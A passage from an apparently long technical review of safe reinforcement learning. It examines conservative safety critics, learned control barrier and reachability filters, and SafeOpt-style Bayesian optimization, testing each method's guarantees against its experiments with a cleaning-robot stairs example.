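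The designers cannot know m before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume its largest possible value, 2. Δ must then exceed 28 to guarantee the allowed rate. But the program caps danger scores at 1, and if they also stay above zero, an advantage cannot be off by more than 2. The condition therefore cannot be met under the experimental settings.

Smaller policy steps would shrink the last term, but they would also weaken the pessimism, because p and q would be closer together. The paper's formula for a sufficient α therefore divides by the average of p/q − 1 between successive policies. For two policies that differ by the full step limit, this average is roughly 0.02, so α would have to be at least about 1,400, but the experiments used 0.5.

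The proof also assumes that every executed action passed the threshold, which is false whenever the fallback acts. According to the paper's appendix, the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is inaccurate. Under a further theorem, total failures grow only with the square root of the number of steps if the designers lower χ at a suitable rate, so four times the experience would bring about twice the failures. But the theorem's proof drops the last two terms of the bound, which is valid only if the overestimate outweighs the policy change.

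### How often the agents failed

The experiments covered five simulated tasks with four random seeds each. In two tasks, a point-shaped agent or a car had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without letting it leave a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand. The comparison included ordinary reinforcement learning with and without a penalty for failures, constrained policy optimization (an established method for learning under safety limits), and a gate that used 20 critics instead of a conservative one.

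CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Constrained policy optimization and the 20 critics also got close to zero failures eventually, but CSC got there much earlier, which is the advantage that matters for a gate that has to work during training.

Failures still occurred when the allowed rate was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to errors in the critic early in training. They report that failure rates fell below the specified threshold after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. The experiments therefore support the claim that failure rates stay below the threshold only after this early period.

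It is less clear that pessimism caused the improvement. The researchers tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance. In the two-action example, these values would raise the score of driving on by 10, 100 and 1,000 percentage points before any cap. Either the neural network and the cap remove most of this difference, or much of the benefit comes from picking the lowest-scoring of 100 actions. The comparison does not include a run with α at zero, which would help separate these explanations.

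A little prior data made all methods fail considerably less often, and CSC benefited particularly. The car began training with 1,000 records already in its buffer, each marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap.

### Learning danger from a log alone

If even a few failures are unacceptable, the designers can train the danger score entirely on old logs before switching on the gate. The score then stays fixed while the agent acts, but nothing corrects its errors.

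*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) applies the idea to control barrier functions, which give each state a safety value, positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. A filter changes each proposed action only as much as needed to keep this value from falling too fast as it nears zero. To make the function conservative, the training program samples random actions in logged safe states, predicts the resulting states with a learned model of the environment, and lowers the safety values of those predicted states. The filter should then steer the system away from dangerous states and from unfamiliar ones, where the function's values are unreliable.

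In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal using only overhead images. The table shows the results over 50 runs for a controller trained to imitate the log.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 36% |
| Ordinary barrier function | 68% | 6% |
| Conservative barrier function | 86% | 0% |
| Conservative, with logged states also pushed towards safety | 58% | 34% |

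Here the agent was both safer and more successful with the pessimistic filter than with the ordinary one. Tabbara and Sibai's method leaves out the other half of conservative Q-learning, which makes logged behaviour look better. The last row shows that with that half restored, the filter prevented almost no collisions. That half causes the same error that made braking score too low in the two-action example. The error did no harm in an easier version of the task, where the agent received its position directly and both filters avoided all collisions.

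In a simulated swimming task, the conservative filter reduced the average cost of speeding from 1.49 to 0.59, where 1 is the limit, with little loss of reward. The ordinary filter raised the cost to 2.34. But for the two locomotion tasks, the researchers picked the best settings and training checkpoints before averaging, which probably makes the results somewhat too favourable. Someone with only a log would have to test the filter on the real system to choose this way. Tabbara and Sibai also offer no formal guarantee of safety.

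They also tested a cruder form of pessimism, which labelled every state reached through a random action as unsafe. The average cost in the swimming task rose to between 6.6 and 6.9, over four times the cost without any filter. Many of these states lie next to logged safe ones, so the network received contradictory labels for nearly identical states, which made the learned safety value unreliable despite the intended pessimism.

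An offline critic may be useful before it finishes training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tested its cost critic after 20%, 50% and 80% of the usual training steps and found only slightly more constraint violations. This suggests that incomplete training can be a minor problem when the log is adequate, but the experiment did not test logs that lack important failures.

### Using only what the log contains

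A training program can avoid scoring unlogged actions instead of assuming they are dangerous. The Bellman update normally needs a score for the policy's next action, which may not be in the log. Expectile regression removes that need by weighting overestimates and underestimates differently, so that the estimate for the next state is close to the best outcome among its logged actions instead of their average.

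Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) use this technique to learn a barrier function in *V-OCBF*. They argue that conservative barrier functions often make the safe region much too small. In their test with a simulated ground vehicle, their filter kept 98.3% of episodes safe, compared with 93.6% for Tabbara and Sibai's. But the learned safe regions were almost the same size, at 92.6% and 90.9% on the paper's measure. The difference in safety may be due more to the learned model of the environment that Tabbara and Sibai use during training. When Tayal and colleagues trained a barrier function with such a model, safe episodes dropped to 94.6%.

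Some methods combine this technique with a milder form of pessimism. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains two critics and uses the higher danger score. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, which only partly offsets the winner's curse. If the system picks the lowest-scoring of ten equally dangerous actions, the chosen score is typically 1.5 standard deviations too low with one critic and about 0.65 too low with two. Two critics trained on the same log will also share some errors, which taking the higher score cannot correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses a larger group of networks and gives more weight to the pessimistic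 ones.

Keswani and colleagues also bias their critic toward flagging distant danger. A violation counts as 25 and a safe state as −1, and the critic classifies any state with a score above zero as dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain violation keeps the score above zero up to 324 steps in advance. If a violation counted as 1, the limit would be 68 steps.

In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) show how false alarms can spread in an offline method. Their program starts with all states that are safe at the moment and repeatedly removes those from which, according to the log, the agent has too little chance of staying in the remaining set. A later round can remove a state that was wrongly kept, but a wrongly removed state never comes back, and its loss can cause the program to remove the states that lead to it. The program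 therefore protects from removal any recorded state that was followed by a long enough run of safe steps. Without this protection, the agent earned less reward and incurred more safety costs.

The guarantee requires accurate estimates and a log with enough safe behaviour. Suppose the program keeps a state only if it estimates at least a 10% chance that the logged behaviour continues safely. If an estimate is too high by 10 percentage points or more, the program could keep a state with no safe continuation. If estimates can be up to 5 points too low, the logged behaviour must have at least a 15% chance of continuing safely from every state the program is meant to keep. Training a neural network on a finite log does not ensure such small errors everywhere. The theorem also assumes that each action has a fixed outcome.

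### When pessimism stops the agent

Pessimism about unlogged actions protects the agent if the log contains a safe action everywhere the agent may go, because the familiar action is then a safe one. For example, if the log shows the cleaning robot braking at the landing, a pessimistic gate makes it brake there. But the gate's penalty depends on how common an action is in the log, so the gate favours fast driving if the log contains nothing else.

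The penalty also has to preserve differences between the scores of different actions. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that moderate pessimism in a reward critic discouraged unlogged actions, but too much appeared to lower values across the board, and the critic became worse at telling well-supported actions from poorly supported ones. A danger critic with too large a penalty would similarly rate every action as dangerous. A fixed threshold would then reject every action, and a fallback that picks the lowest score would have little information to go on. Bharadhwaj and colleagues foresaw that with a very large α, their program would keep sampling forever without finding an action that passed, so they stop it after 100 samples.

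*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is especially strict, training its cost critic to estimate the cost of unlogged actions as above the limit. Wang and Zhang compared its method with their own on 17 tasks. In all nine driving tasks, its agents stayed within the limit but barely moved and earned a slightly negative reward, while the other methods averaged between 0.40 and 0.71. In four of the eight robot tasks, its agents exceeded the limit, once by a factor of almost 14. A possible reason for both failures, which Tayal and colleagues also mention, is that very high costs for unlogged actions distort the critic's other estimates.

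Wang and Zhang's method stayed within the limit on all 17 tasks. It runs the policy's action if that action passes the gate and otherwise picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. When the researchers made it pick that candidate every time, the agent earned much less reward and incurred higher costs than with the gate. This result casts doubt on CSC's practice of always running the lowest-scoring of 100 samples.

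Making the safety threshold stricter also eventually stopped helping. In a task where a drone flies in circles, requiring a 20% estimated chance of safe continuation instead of 0.5% reduced both cost and reward. At 30%, reward fell further but cost rose again.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online learning algorithms usually overestimate the value of uncertain actions so that the agent will try them. Offline algorithms underestimate that value because they cannot collect the missing data. CSC applies the same pessimism while learning online, so it can also delay collecting the evidence that would make the pessimism unnecessary.

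Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed that early failures can leave an agent stuck even without a gate. Their agent had to cross a small grid-shaped island without stepping into the water, which ended the episode with a penalty. After some failures, its reward critic gave low values to nearly all states, and the agent moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When the researchers added each square's distance from the water to the agent's input, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. A general increase in caution would not have helped the agent distinguish risky squares from safe ones, as it needed to do.

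The researchers then replaced the given distance with a network that learns from experience how many steps separate a state from failure. Across four simulated tasks, agents with this extra input learned faster and were safer during training than the same agents without it.

Pessimism can also be temporary. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a real race car started with a policy trained on a fixed log, with penalties on reward and cost wherever the learned model was uncertain. It then kept learning on the track and reached near-optimal performance while satisfying its safety constraint throughout. In the paper's tests, more pessimism during learning made the agent meet its constraint more reliably but perform worse.

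## A filter learned at the same time as the policy it restrains

Most of the danger scores so far estimate how likely a failure is. If a sensor measures how far the system is from failing, a filter can use a different score, the reachability safety value. This is the closest the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on:

V(x) = max over policies of (min over future times t of c(xₜ))

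Here x is the current state, xₜ is the state after time t, and c is the measured margin, which turns negative when the system fails. If V is zero or more, some way of acting avoids failure forever. Otherwise failure is unavoidable, even if the system has not failed yet.

Suppose the cleaning robot is 2.5 metres from the stairs and rolling straight towards them at 2 metres per second. If it can brake at 1 m/s², it needs 2 metres to stop, so V is 0.5. On a wet floor that limits braking to 0.8 m/s², it needs the whole 2.5 metres, so V is 0 and only full braking prevents a fall.

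When a filter learns alongside a policy, the reachability value V has the advantage of giving the critic a fixed target. V is defined for the safest possible policy, so it stays the same whatever the task policy learns, whereas the correct danger score in SQRL or CSC changes whenever the policy improves. The critic's data still depend on what the policy does.

### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

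Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, train two networks on recorded transitions, one for V and one for its rate of change, without a model of the system. Like the barrier-function filters described earlier, theirs runs the permitted action that is closest to the proposed one. An action u is permitted if

(rate of change of V under u) + α · V ≥ 0

The user chooses the gain α, and a larger gain lets V fall faster. Kim and Kim assume that commands enter the equations of motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do, so V's rate of change is also linear in u. Finding the closest permitted action is then a quadratic program (QP), a small optimisation problem that a solver can handle at every control step.

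On the dry floor, an acceleration of u changes the robot's V at a rate of −2(1 + u). With α = 1, the condition becomes u ≤ −0.75, so if the policy proposes to hold speed, the filter makes the robot brake at 0.75 m/s². With α = 5, the condition is u ≤ 0.25, so the robot may accelerate at up to 0.25 m/s². If the floor is wet but the critic has learned only from dry floors, both settings allow too little braking, because the robot needs to brake at 0.8 m/s² immediately.

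If no action meets the condition, the fallback runs the action that raises the learned V fastest. Kim and Kim expect this to happen occasionally before the networks have converged. The QP has a solution whenever the highest rate of change that the network predicts for V, plus α times the learned V, is at least zero. But an overestimate of V, the most dangerous kind of error, makes a solution more likely and so does not trigger the fallback. The fallback also relies on the same networks as the filter.

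### What the convergence result requires

The recursion for V does not reliably converge without discounting, so Kim and Kim add a discount factor. They prove that each update of V then shrinks its largest error by at least that factor, and that the same holds for the rate of change. However, each proof treats the other quantity as fixed. In training, both networks change together, each using slowly updated copies of the other's estimates. The theorems do not cover this joint training or the networks' approximation errors. They also assume exact updates for all states and actions, which a finite set of records does not provide.

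The discount factor rises during training from about 0.905 to 0.9999 per step, which lets the filter account for more distant crashes but slows the correction of its errors. Suppose a system has a margin of 1 until an unavoidable crash takes it to −1. Even a perfect critic gives this system a positive value if the crash is at least seven steps away under the initial discount factor, or over 6,900 steps away under the final one. Halving the guaranteed bound on the critic's error likewise takes seven exact updates at first and about 6,900 by the end.

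The algorithm switches the filter on at the first step, when both networks are still random and the replay buffer is empty. Random commands drive the system, and an episode ends when the margin turns negative. In a simple test with a known solution, the learned functions came close to that solution for four different time steps.

Kim and Kim then used the filter with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on an inverted double pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. They report significantly fewer failures before convergence than for PPO alone, PPO with an adaptive penalty, and PPO with another learned filter. The rewards were also higher and came sooner. A version of their filter that switched abruptly to the safest action did worse. The paper plots the failures as curves without giving totals, and it does not make clear whether the filter had finished training before PPO began.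 If it had, the comparison may omit the failures from which the filter learned, much as SQRL moves failures into a practice phase.

After training, the researchers ran the filter a million times on each system. The QP had no solution in 0.23% of calls on the hopping robot and always had one on the three simpler systems. They don't report this rate for the period before convergence, when it would matter most.

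### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not stop a policy from learning the task well, even if it keeps overriding the policy. A state is recoverable if some policy is certain to avoid failure from there. In every recoverable state, a perfect filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if that action is certain to lead to another recoverable state, and otherwise replaces it with one that is.

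The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so for the policy, "drive at the stairs" is an action that makes the robot brake. Because the filtered environment has fixed rules and bounded rewards, learning algorithms that converge in ordinary environments also converge here, provided they still explore enough.

The proof of optimality uses two Bellman equations. One maximizes over all proposals after filtering, and the other maximizes over safe actions only. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so both equations maximize over the same set of executed actions. They therefore have the same unique solution, and the best filtered policy achieves the same return as the best policy that never fails.

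This argument fails for a half-learned filter, for three reasons. First, a miss lets through an action that may take the system out of the recoverable states. Outside them, no policy can guarantee safety and the definition of a perfect filter no longer applies. If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss in 500 steps is 39%. Second, a false alarm removes a safe action, which lowers the achievable reward if the best policy needs that action. Third, the filter is still changing, so the same proposed action may make the robot brake at one point in training and drive on at another. The policy is then learning in an environment whose rules change, so the usual convergence proofs do not apply.

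In the paper's experiments, the researchers first trained the filter for two million steps, then compared the task policies after 100,000 steps in one driving task and 150,000 in the other. They built two gates from a learned safety value and fallback policy. The first gate accepted an action if the action's learned safety value was high enough. It allowed some violations, though fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning or constrained policy optimization. The researchers chose its threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations, whereas other methods adjust the threshold during use.

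The second gate, which had no violations, simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the simulated car came to a stop. If the fallback is poor, more simulations fail, so learning errors cause the gate to refuse safe actions rather than accept unsafe ones. But this requires an accurate simulator and a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

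### How the gate distorts its own data

A critic can also fail because its training data lacks the actions it must judge. This happens easily in reachability learning, because V depends on the safest actions and training tends to collect those. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* fixed this problem in its critic by mixing in data from the task policy. That critic was trained inside a learned model of the environment, so the imbalance did not come from a gate in operation.

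A working gate can cause a similar imbalance. With α = 1, the cleaning robot's filter turns every proposal to speed up, hold speed or brake gently into braking at 0.75 m/s². If the policy always proposes driving on, the buffer contains only that braking action for this state. Kim and Kim's critic has to estimate how safety changes with the command, and a single action does not determine that slope. This is a milder form of censored feedback, because the robot still records the corrected action. Records from similar states may fill the gap if the filter intervened less there.

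The margin signal can also cause problems. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* uses images that people have labeled safe or failed. A network trained on such labels gives a margin that stays nearly flat until it drops suddenly at the boundary, so the filter can barely distinguish safer actions from riskier ones until failure is close. The researchers added a penalty that makes the learned margin change gradually. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the margin's largest single-step change from 1.2 to 0.17 on average.

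They then tested the filters on the robot arm with the open bag of sweets, in 60 trials each.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Corrects actions, abrupt margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Corrects actions, gradual margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Correcting actions instead of refusing them therefore helped only when the critic could also compare them.

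### Which action to record

A danger critic has to learn from executed actions rather than proposed ones, so Kim and Kim's algorithm stores the executed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) extends the rule to the critic that predicts reward. That critic estimates the value of the filtered policy only if it also learns from executed actions.

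This is compatible with the optimality theorem, in which the policy learns from its proposals, because the theorem's filter never changes. A record that proposing to drive at the stairs leads to braking therefore stays true. If the filter changes, that record may become false, but a record of the executed action still describes the physics correctly.

Kushwaha and Biron's filter can also become less reliable as the policy learns. They fitted a linear model to 10,000 transitions from random behaviour, after transforming the state to make its dynamics closer to linear. The filter adds a safety margin that covers 95% of the model's errors on 2,000 other transitions. They note that the margin generally doesn't keep this coverage during learning, because the policy visits states unlike those in the random data.

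For a cart balancing a pole, the margin was only 0.0009 and the final evaluation had no violations, compared with violations in 23% to 35% of steps without a filter. For a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the margin was 1.78 and the robot exceeded the limit in 82.8% of steps, compared with 97.9% without a filter. A margin that large can require corrections larger than the motors can produce. The program then relaxes the safety condition, so the filter keeps running without its guarantee.

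In a walking task, all three tested settings of the filter looked safe after 150,000 training steps because the policy had not yet learned to walk fast. After a million steps, the robot exceeded the limit in 37% of steps with one setting and 84.5% with another. With the third, the filter overrode 85% of actions and the policy never learned to walk properly. The last two results each come from a single training run. Still, a clean safety record early in training may only mean that the policy is not yet capable of the dangerous behaviour.

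### Widening the permitted region in rounds

Eisele and colleagues treat regions where a learned dynamics model is uncertain as unsafe. Each round of their method trains the model, then the filter, then the policy, and the filter stays fixed while the policy is learning. This lets the policy's critic learn from proposed actions. The program discards those records before the next round but keeps the records of executed actions, which train the dynamics model.

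The dynamics model consists of seven networks, and their disagreement is the measure of uncertainty. In simulations with this model, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the system stays safe and the model is sufficiently certain. If either condition fails, it receives −100 and the simulation ends. A small penalty discourages the filter from blocking more than necessary. Half of the simulated proposals are pure noise. The other half come from the previous round's policy with added noise, so the filter trains on task actions before the final task policy exists.

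Many simulations start shortly before a point where an earlier version of the filter failed. When all simulations started from the ordinary starting states instead, failures in the cart task increased.

Eisele and colleagues interpret the filter's score as the expected time until the system leaves the safe and certain region. With their discount factor of 0.99, a score of zero corresponds to 69 steps. But this conversion is exact only if the exit time is fixed. A system with a 50% chance of leaving the region immediately and a 50% chance of never leaving also scores zero. Unlike a worst-case value, an average like this can hide a large immediate risk.

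The test a filter must pass before it is used in the real environment is also weaker than it may sound. The program measures how long the filter keeps simulated episodes going and ends training when the average stops improving. It sets no minimum safety standard, and the simulations use the same model the filter was trained on, so they share that model's errors.

Even so, the filters achieved the reduction in failures described earlier, in experiments with ten random seeds per task. In the cart task, the goal was far outside the initial data, so the region where the model was certain had to grow considerably. The region did grow, there was at most one failure during training, and returns were higher than with the other safe methods. In the walking task, where the state has 17 dimensions, returns were similar to those of PPO with an adaptive penalty. But the certain region grew less than in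 the cart task and performance stagnated, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of expanding the region in many dimensions. A method that ignored safety achieved higher returns in both tasks.

The first filter also needs data, and Eisele and colleagues supplied 30,000 recorded steps for the cart and four million for the walker, or 100 times as many as the policy collects in the real environment in one round. They gave the competing methods the same number of steps before counting failures. The walker's data came from a partly trained agent that was learning to step forward and keep its balance, with random actions mixed in. The reported failure totals exclude any falls while that agent was training or collecting the data.

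## A safe set certified from a few measurements

Eisele and colleagues widen the permitted region in rounds, but their first filter needs tens of thousands of recorded steps. SafeOpt, presented by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), can start from a single setting known to be safe. It tunes a system's settings instead of judging individual actions. Each trial runs the system with one setting, such as a top speed or a controller gain, and returns a noisy measurement of a quantity f. The goal is to make f as high as possible without ever letting it fall below a limit h. Unlike a danger score, f is high when the system is safe.

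The gate permits a setting only if the data show with high confidence that f is at least h there. With little data, it therefore refuses almost every setting. This is meant to make the guarantee hold from the first measurement, even if the estimate has not converged, but the guarantee does assume a known limit on how complicated f is.

### Predicting an untried setting

Suppose the engineers want to raise the cleaning robot's top speed. In each trial the robot drives towards the stairs and starts braking 2 metres before the edge. The margin f is the distance left when it stops, so h is zero. The robot brakes at 1 m/s², so the true margin at speed v is 2 − v²/2, and every speed up to 2 m/s is safe. The engineers know only that 1 m/s is safe. They measure a margin of 1.5 metres at that speed, with a typical error of 0.1 metres.

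A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data, it gives the margin at every speed a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre. A kernel k states how strongly the margins at two speeds are correlated. The common squared exponential kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the difference between the speeds and ℓ is the length scale, here 0.5 m/s. Speeds 0.1 m/s apart then have a correlation of 0.98, and speeds 1 m/s apart have one of 0.14. Gaussian process regression updates this distribution with data. After one measurement y with noise variance σ², the prediction for another speed has

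mean = k · y/(1 + σ²) and variance = 1 − k²/(1 + σ²)

With more measurements, a matrix of correlations replaces the single correlation k. At 1.1 m/s, the predicted margin is 1.46 metres with a standard deviation of 0.22 metres. At 1.4 m/s, it is 1.08 metres with a standard deviation of 0.69 metres.

The confidence interval is the mean plus or minus β standard deviations. With β = 2, its lower end is 1.01 at 1.1 m/s and −0.30 at 1.4 m/s. A gate that requires a lower end of at least zero permits speeds from 0.67 to 1.33 m/s. It refuses slower speeds because the kernel does not encode that slower is safer.

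### How the safe set grows

The original SafeOpt extends the safe set with a Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of the setting. A new setting x′ joins the set if some x already in it satisfies

(lower bound at x) − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that doesn't need L because it applies the lower bound directly to the new setting, as in the robot example.

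In each round, the program looks within the safe set for settings that could be the best one and for settings whose measurement could enlarge the set. It tries the most uncertain of these. The result narrows the intervals for nearby settings, so more of them may qualify as safe. If a range of unsafe settings separates the start from a better safe region, SafeOpt cannot reach that region. Its second guarantee, that it eventually finds a nearly optimal setting, therefore covers only the settings it can reach safely.

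By the theorem, every trial in the run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. So δ = 1% allows a 1% chance that the run contains any violation, not 1% per trial. The intervals must hold for all settings and all rounds at once. This also prevents the winner's curse, because if no lower bound is too high, the most attractive setting cannot be one that was certified safe by mistake. Other methods get the same kind of protection from confidence intervals on transition probabilities or from a set of hypotheses.

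### How complicated the function may be

The intervals are valid only if β is large enough, and the required β depends on the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains the functions built by adding up bumps shaped like the kernel. A single bump has a norm equal to its height, and the sum of two distant bumps of heights 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. If the norm of f is at most B, the values of f at two settings with correlation k differ by at most B · √(2 − 2k). For speeds 0.1 m/s apart, the difference is at most 2 metres if B is 10 and half a metre if B is 2.5. B therefore limits how abruptly the margin could collapse just beyond the fastest speed tested, where no measurements have been taken yet.

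In the proof by Sui and colleagues, the multiplier for round t is

√(2B² + 300 · γ · ln³(t/δ))

where γ measures how much t observations could reveal about f. For the robot's first measurement, with B = 10 and δ = 1%, this comes to about 260 standard deviations. Even at the speed already measured, the interval would extend 26 metres in each direction.

A later formula gives much smaller multipliers. For the same measurement it gives 14.3, which permits speeds up to 1.01 m/s. With B = 2.5 it gives 6.8, which permits about 1.1 m/s. The choice of B therefore determines how fast the robot may go in its second trial, and the one measurement provides little evidence about which value is right.

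Intuition doesn't help much with B either. Under a squared exponential kernel, every polynomial except zero has an infinite norm over a continuous range of speeds, even one as simple as the robot's margin, 2 − v²/2. If the engineers consider only a finite list of speeds, the margin's norm is finite, but it grows without limit as the list gets finer.

### What happens when engineers pick β themselves

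Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of replaced the proven multiplier β with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They infer that even the original experiments by Sui and colleagues used a heuristic. Unsafe choices were very rare in those experiments, which replayed film ratings and recordings of spinal stimulation in rats, but the theorem does not apply when β is constant.

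Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters by generating 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. They first checked the intervals alone, using 10,000 simulated data sets of 100 measurements for each function. With β = 2, a function left its interval somewhere in an average of 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so some functions left their intervals far more often than others.

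They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials in each run. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs broke the safety limit, and the average across all functions was 3.95%. The table compares this with the later proven formula at δ = 1%, using correct and incorrect limits on the norm. Performance is the value of the setting finally chosen, scaled so that 0% is the safety limit and 100% is the function's maximum. The last row shows a method that does not use the norm for safety.

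| Rule | Never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proven formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proven formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Proven formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with the proven formula Real-β-SafeOpt. With the correct limit, it had no violations. For a function with 10,000 runs and no violations, the failure rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. However, almost a third of runs never got started. The theorem's 1% cap on violations applies to each function separately. With a limit of 2.5, the violation rate averaged 0.86% across functions, but on the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed. The rate for each function matters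 because an engineer tuning one machine cannot know in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

The kernel can be wrong too. In a further test with a different kernel, the researchers set the program's length scale four times too long, which amounts to assuming that f varies more slowly than it does. On the worst function, 943 of 10,000 runs then broke the limit, even though B was set to the function's true norm. In practice, engineers often estimate the length scale from the same few measurements. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues warn in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) that such estimates can be poor, especially early on. The interval may be valid in theory at every sample size, but a program that fits its own kernel again relies on an estimate that has not converged.

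A wrong certificate is also hard to revoke. In the original algorithm, the lower bounds can only rise and the safe set can only grow, because the proof treats every earlier certificate as correct. The algorithm also assumes that f stays the same between trials. If somebody polishes the floor overnight, the algorithm still relies on the old measurements and keeps the old safe set. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) handles changing functions by including time in the kernel, but it still requires a known limit on the norm.

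### Can anyone know the norm?

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound, B. Several descriptions require exact function values, and numerical methods based on them generally give lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound. B can't be tuned by trial and error because the trials would already have to be safe. Choosing a very large B leaves the system stuck at its starting point, and it is unclear what counts as very large.

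A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a numerical limit on this norm. Newer methods often still assume such a limit. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) does so, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the assumption to a learned model of a system's dynamics.

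Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm during the run. Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and sets B near the top of the range of their norms. A neural network's estimate can raise this value further. As data accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate gets tighter. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two.

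Tokmak and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the norm of the real function f is drawn at random from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. They acknowledge that nobody knows the distribution real functions come from, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. It replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution, which at least lets the data influence the result. The settings in their experiments also imply a safety guarantee of about 89% for the entire run, which is weaker than SafeOpt's usual 99%.

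### Using only a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to remove the norm from the safety rule altogether. Their Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) permits a new setting x′ if some earlier trial at x gave a measurement y with

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance on the way to x′. This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process now only decides which permitted setting to try next, so a bad β or kernel can waste trials but cannot cause a violation.

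For the robot, L can be calculated from physics. Its braking distance on the dry floor is v²/2, which grows at a rate of v metres for each extra metre per second, so L = 2 covers all speeds up to 2 m/s. With E = 0.1, the measurement of 1.5 metres at 1 m/s permits speeds up to 1.7 m/s. If the robot tries the fastest permitted speed each time and the measurements are exact, the permitted limit rises to 1.93 m/s and then to 1.95 m/s, close to the true limit of 2 m/s.

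In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations, almost always started exploring, and found better settings than Real-β-SafeOpt, even when Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that LoSBO benefits from exploring optimistically with β = 2, which doesn't make it less safe because its safety doesn't depend on β.

The researchers computed L from the true function and added 10%, so the experiments show how well the rule works with a correct L, but not whether an engineer could find one. Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are also unknown, and that estimating the Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimating L from trials is unsuitable, since those trials must already be safe. They reply that engineers can at least interpret a limit on the slope and check it against physical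 knowledge or a detailed simulation.

That is an advantage, but it doesn't protect against a wrong premise. Suppose the floor is slippery and the robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s², so the correct L is 4, but the engineers still use L = 2. At 1 m/s the margin is 1 metre, so the rule permits 1.45 m/s. At that speed the robot needs 2.1 metres to stop and goes over the edge in its second trial.

The noise assumption does not hold for normally distributed errors, which have no maximum, so any finite E will occasionally be too small. Because the rule uses each measurement separately, averaging repeated trials does not reduce E. LoSBO also lacks a proof that it will eventually find a good setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some cases.

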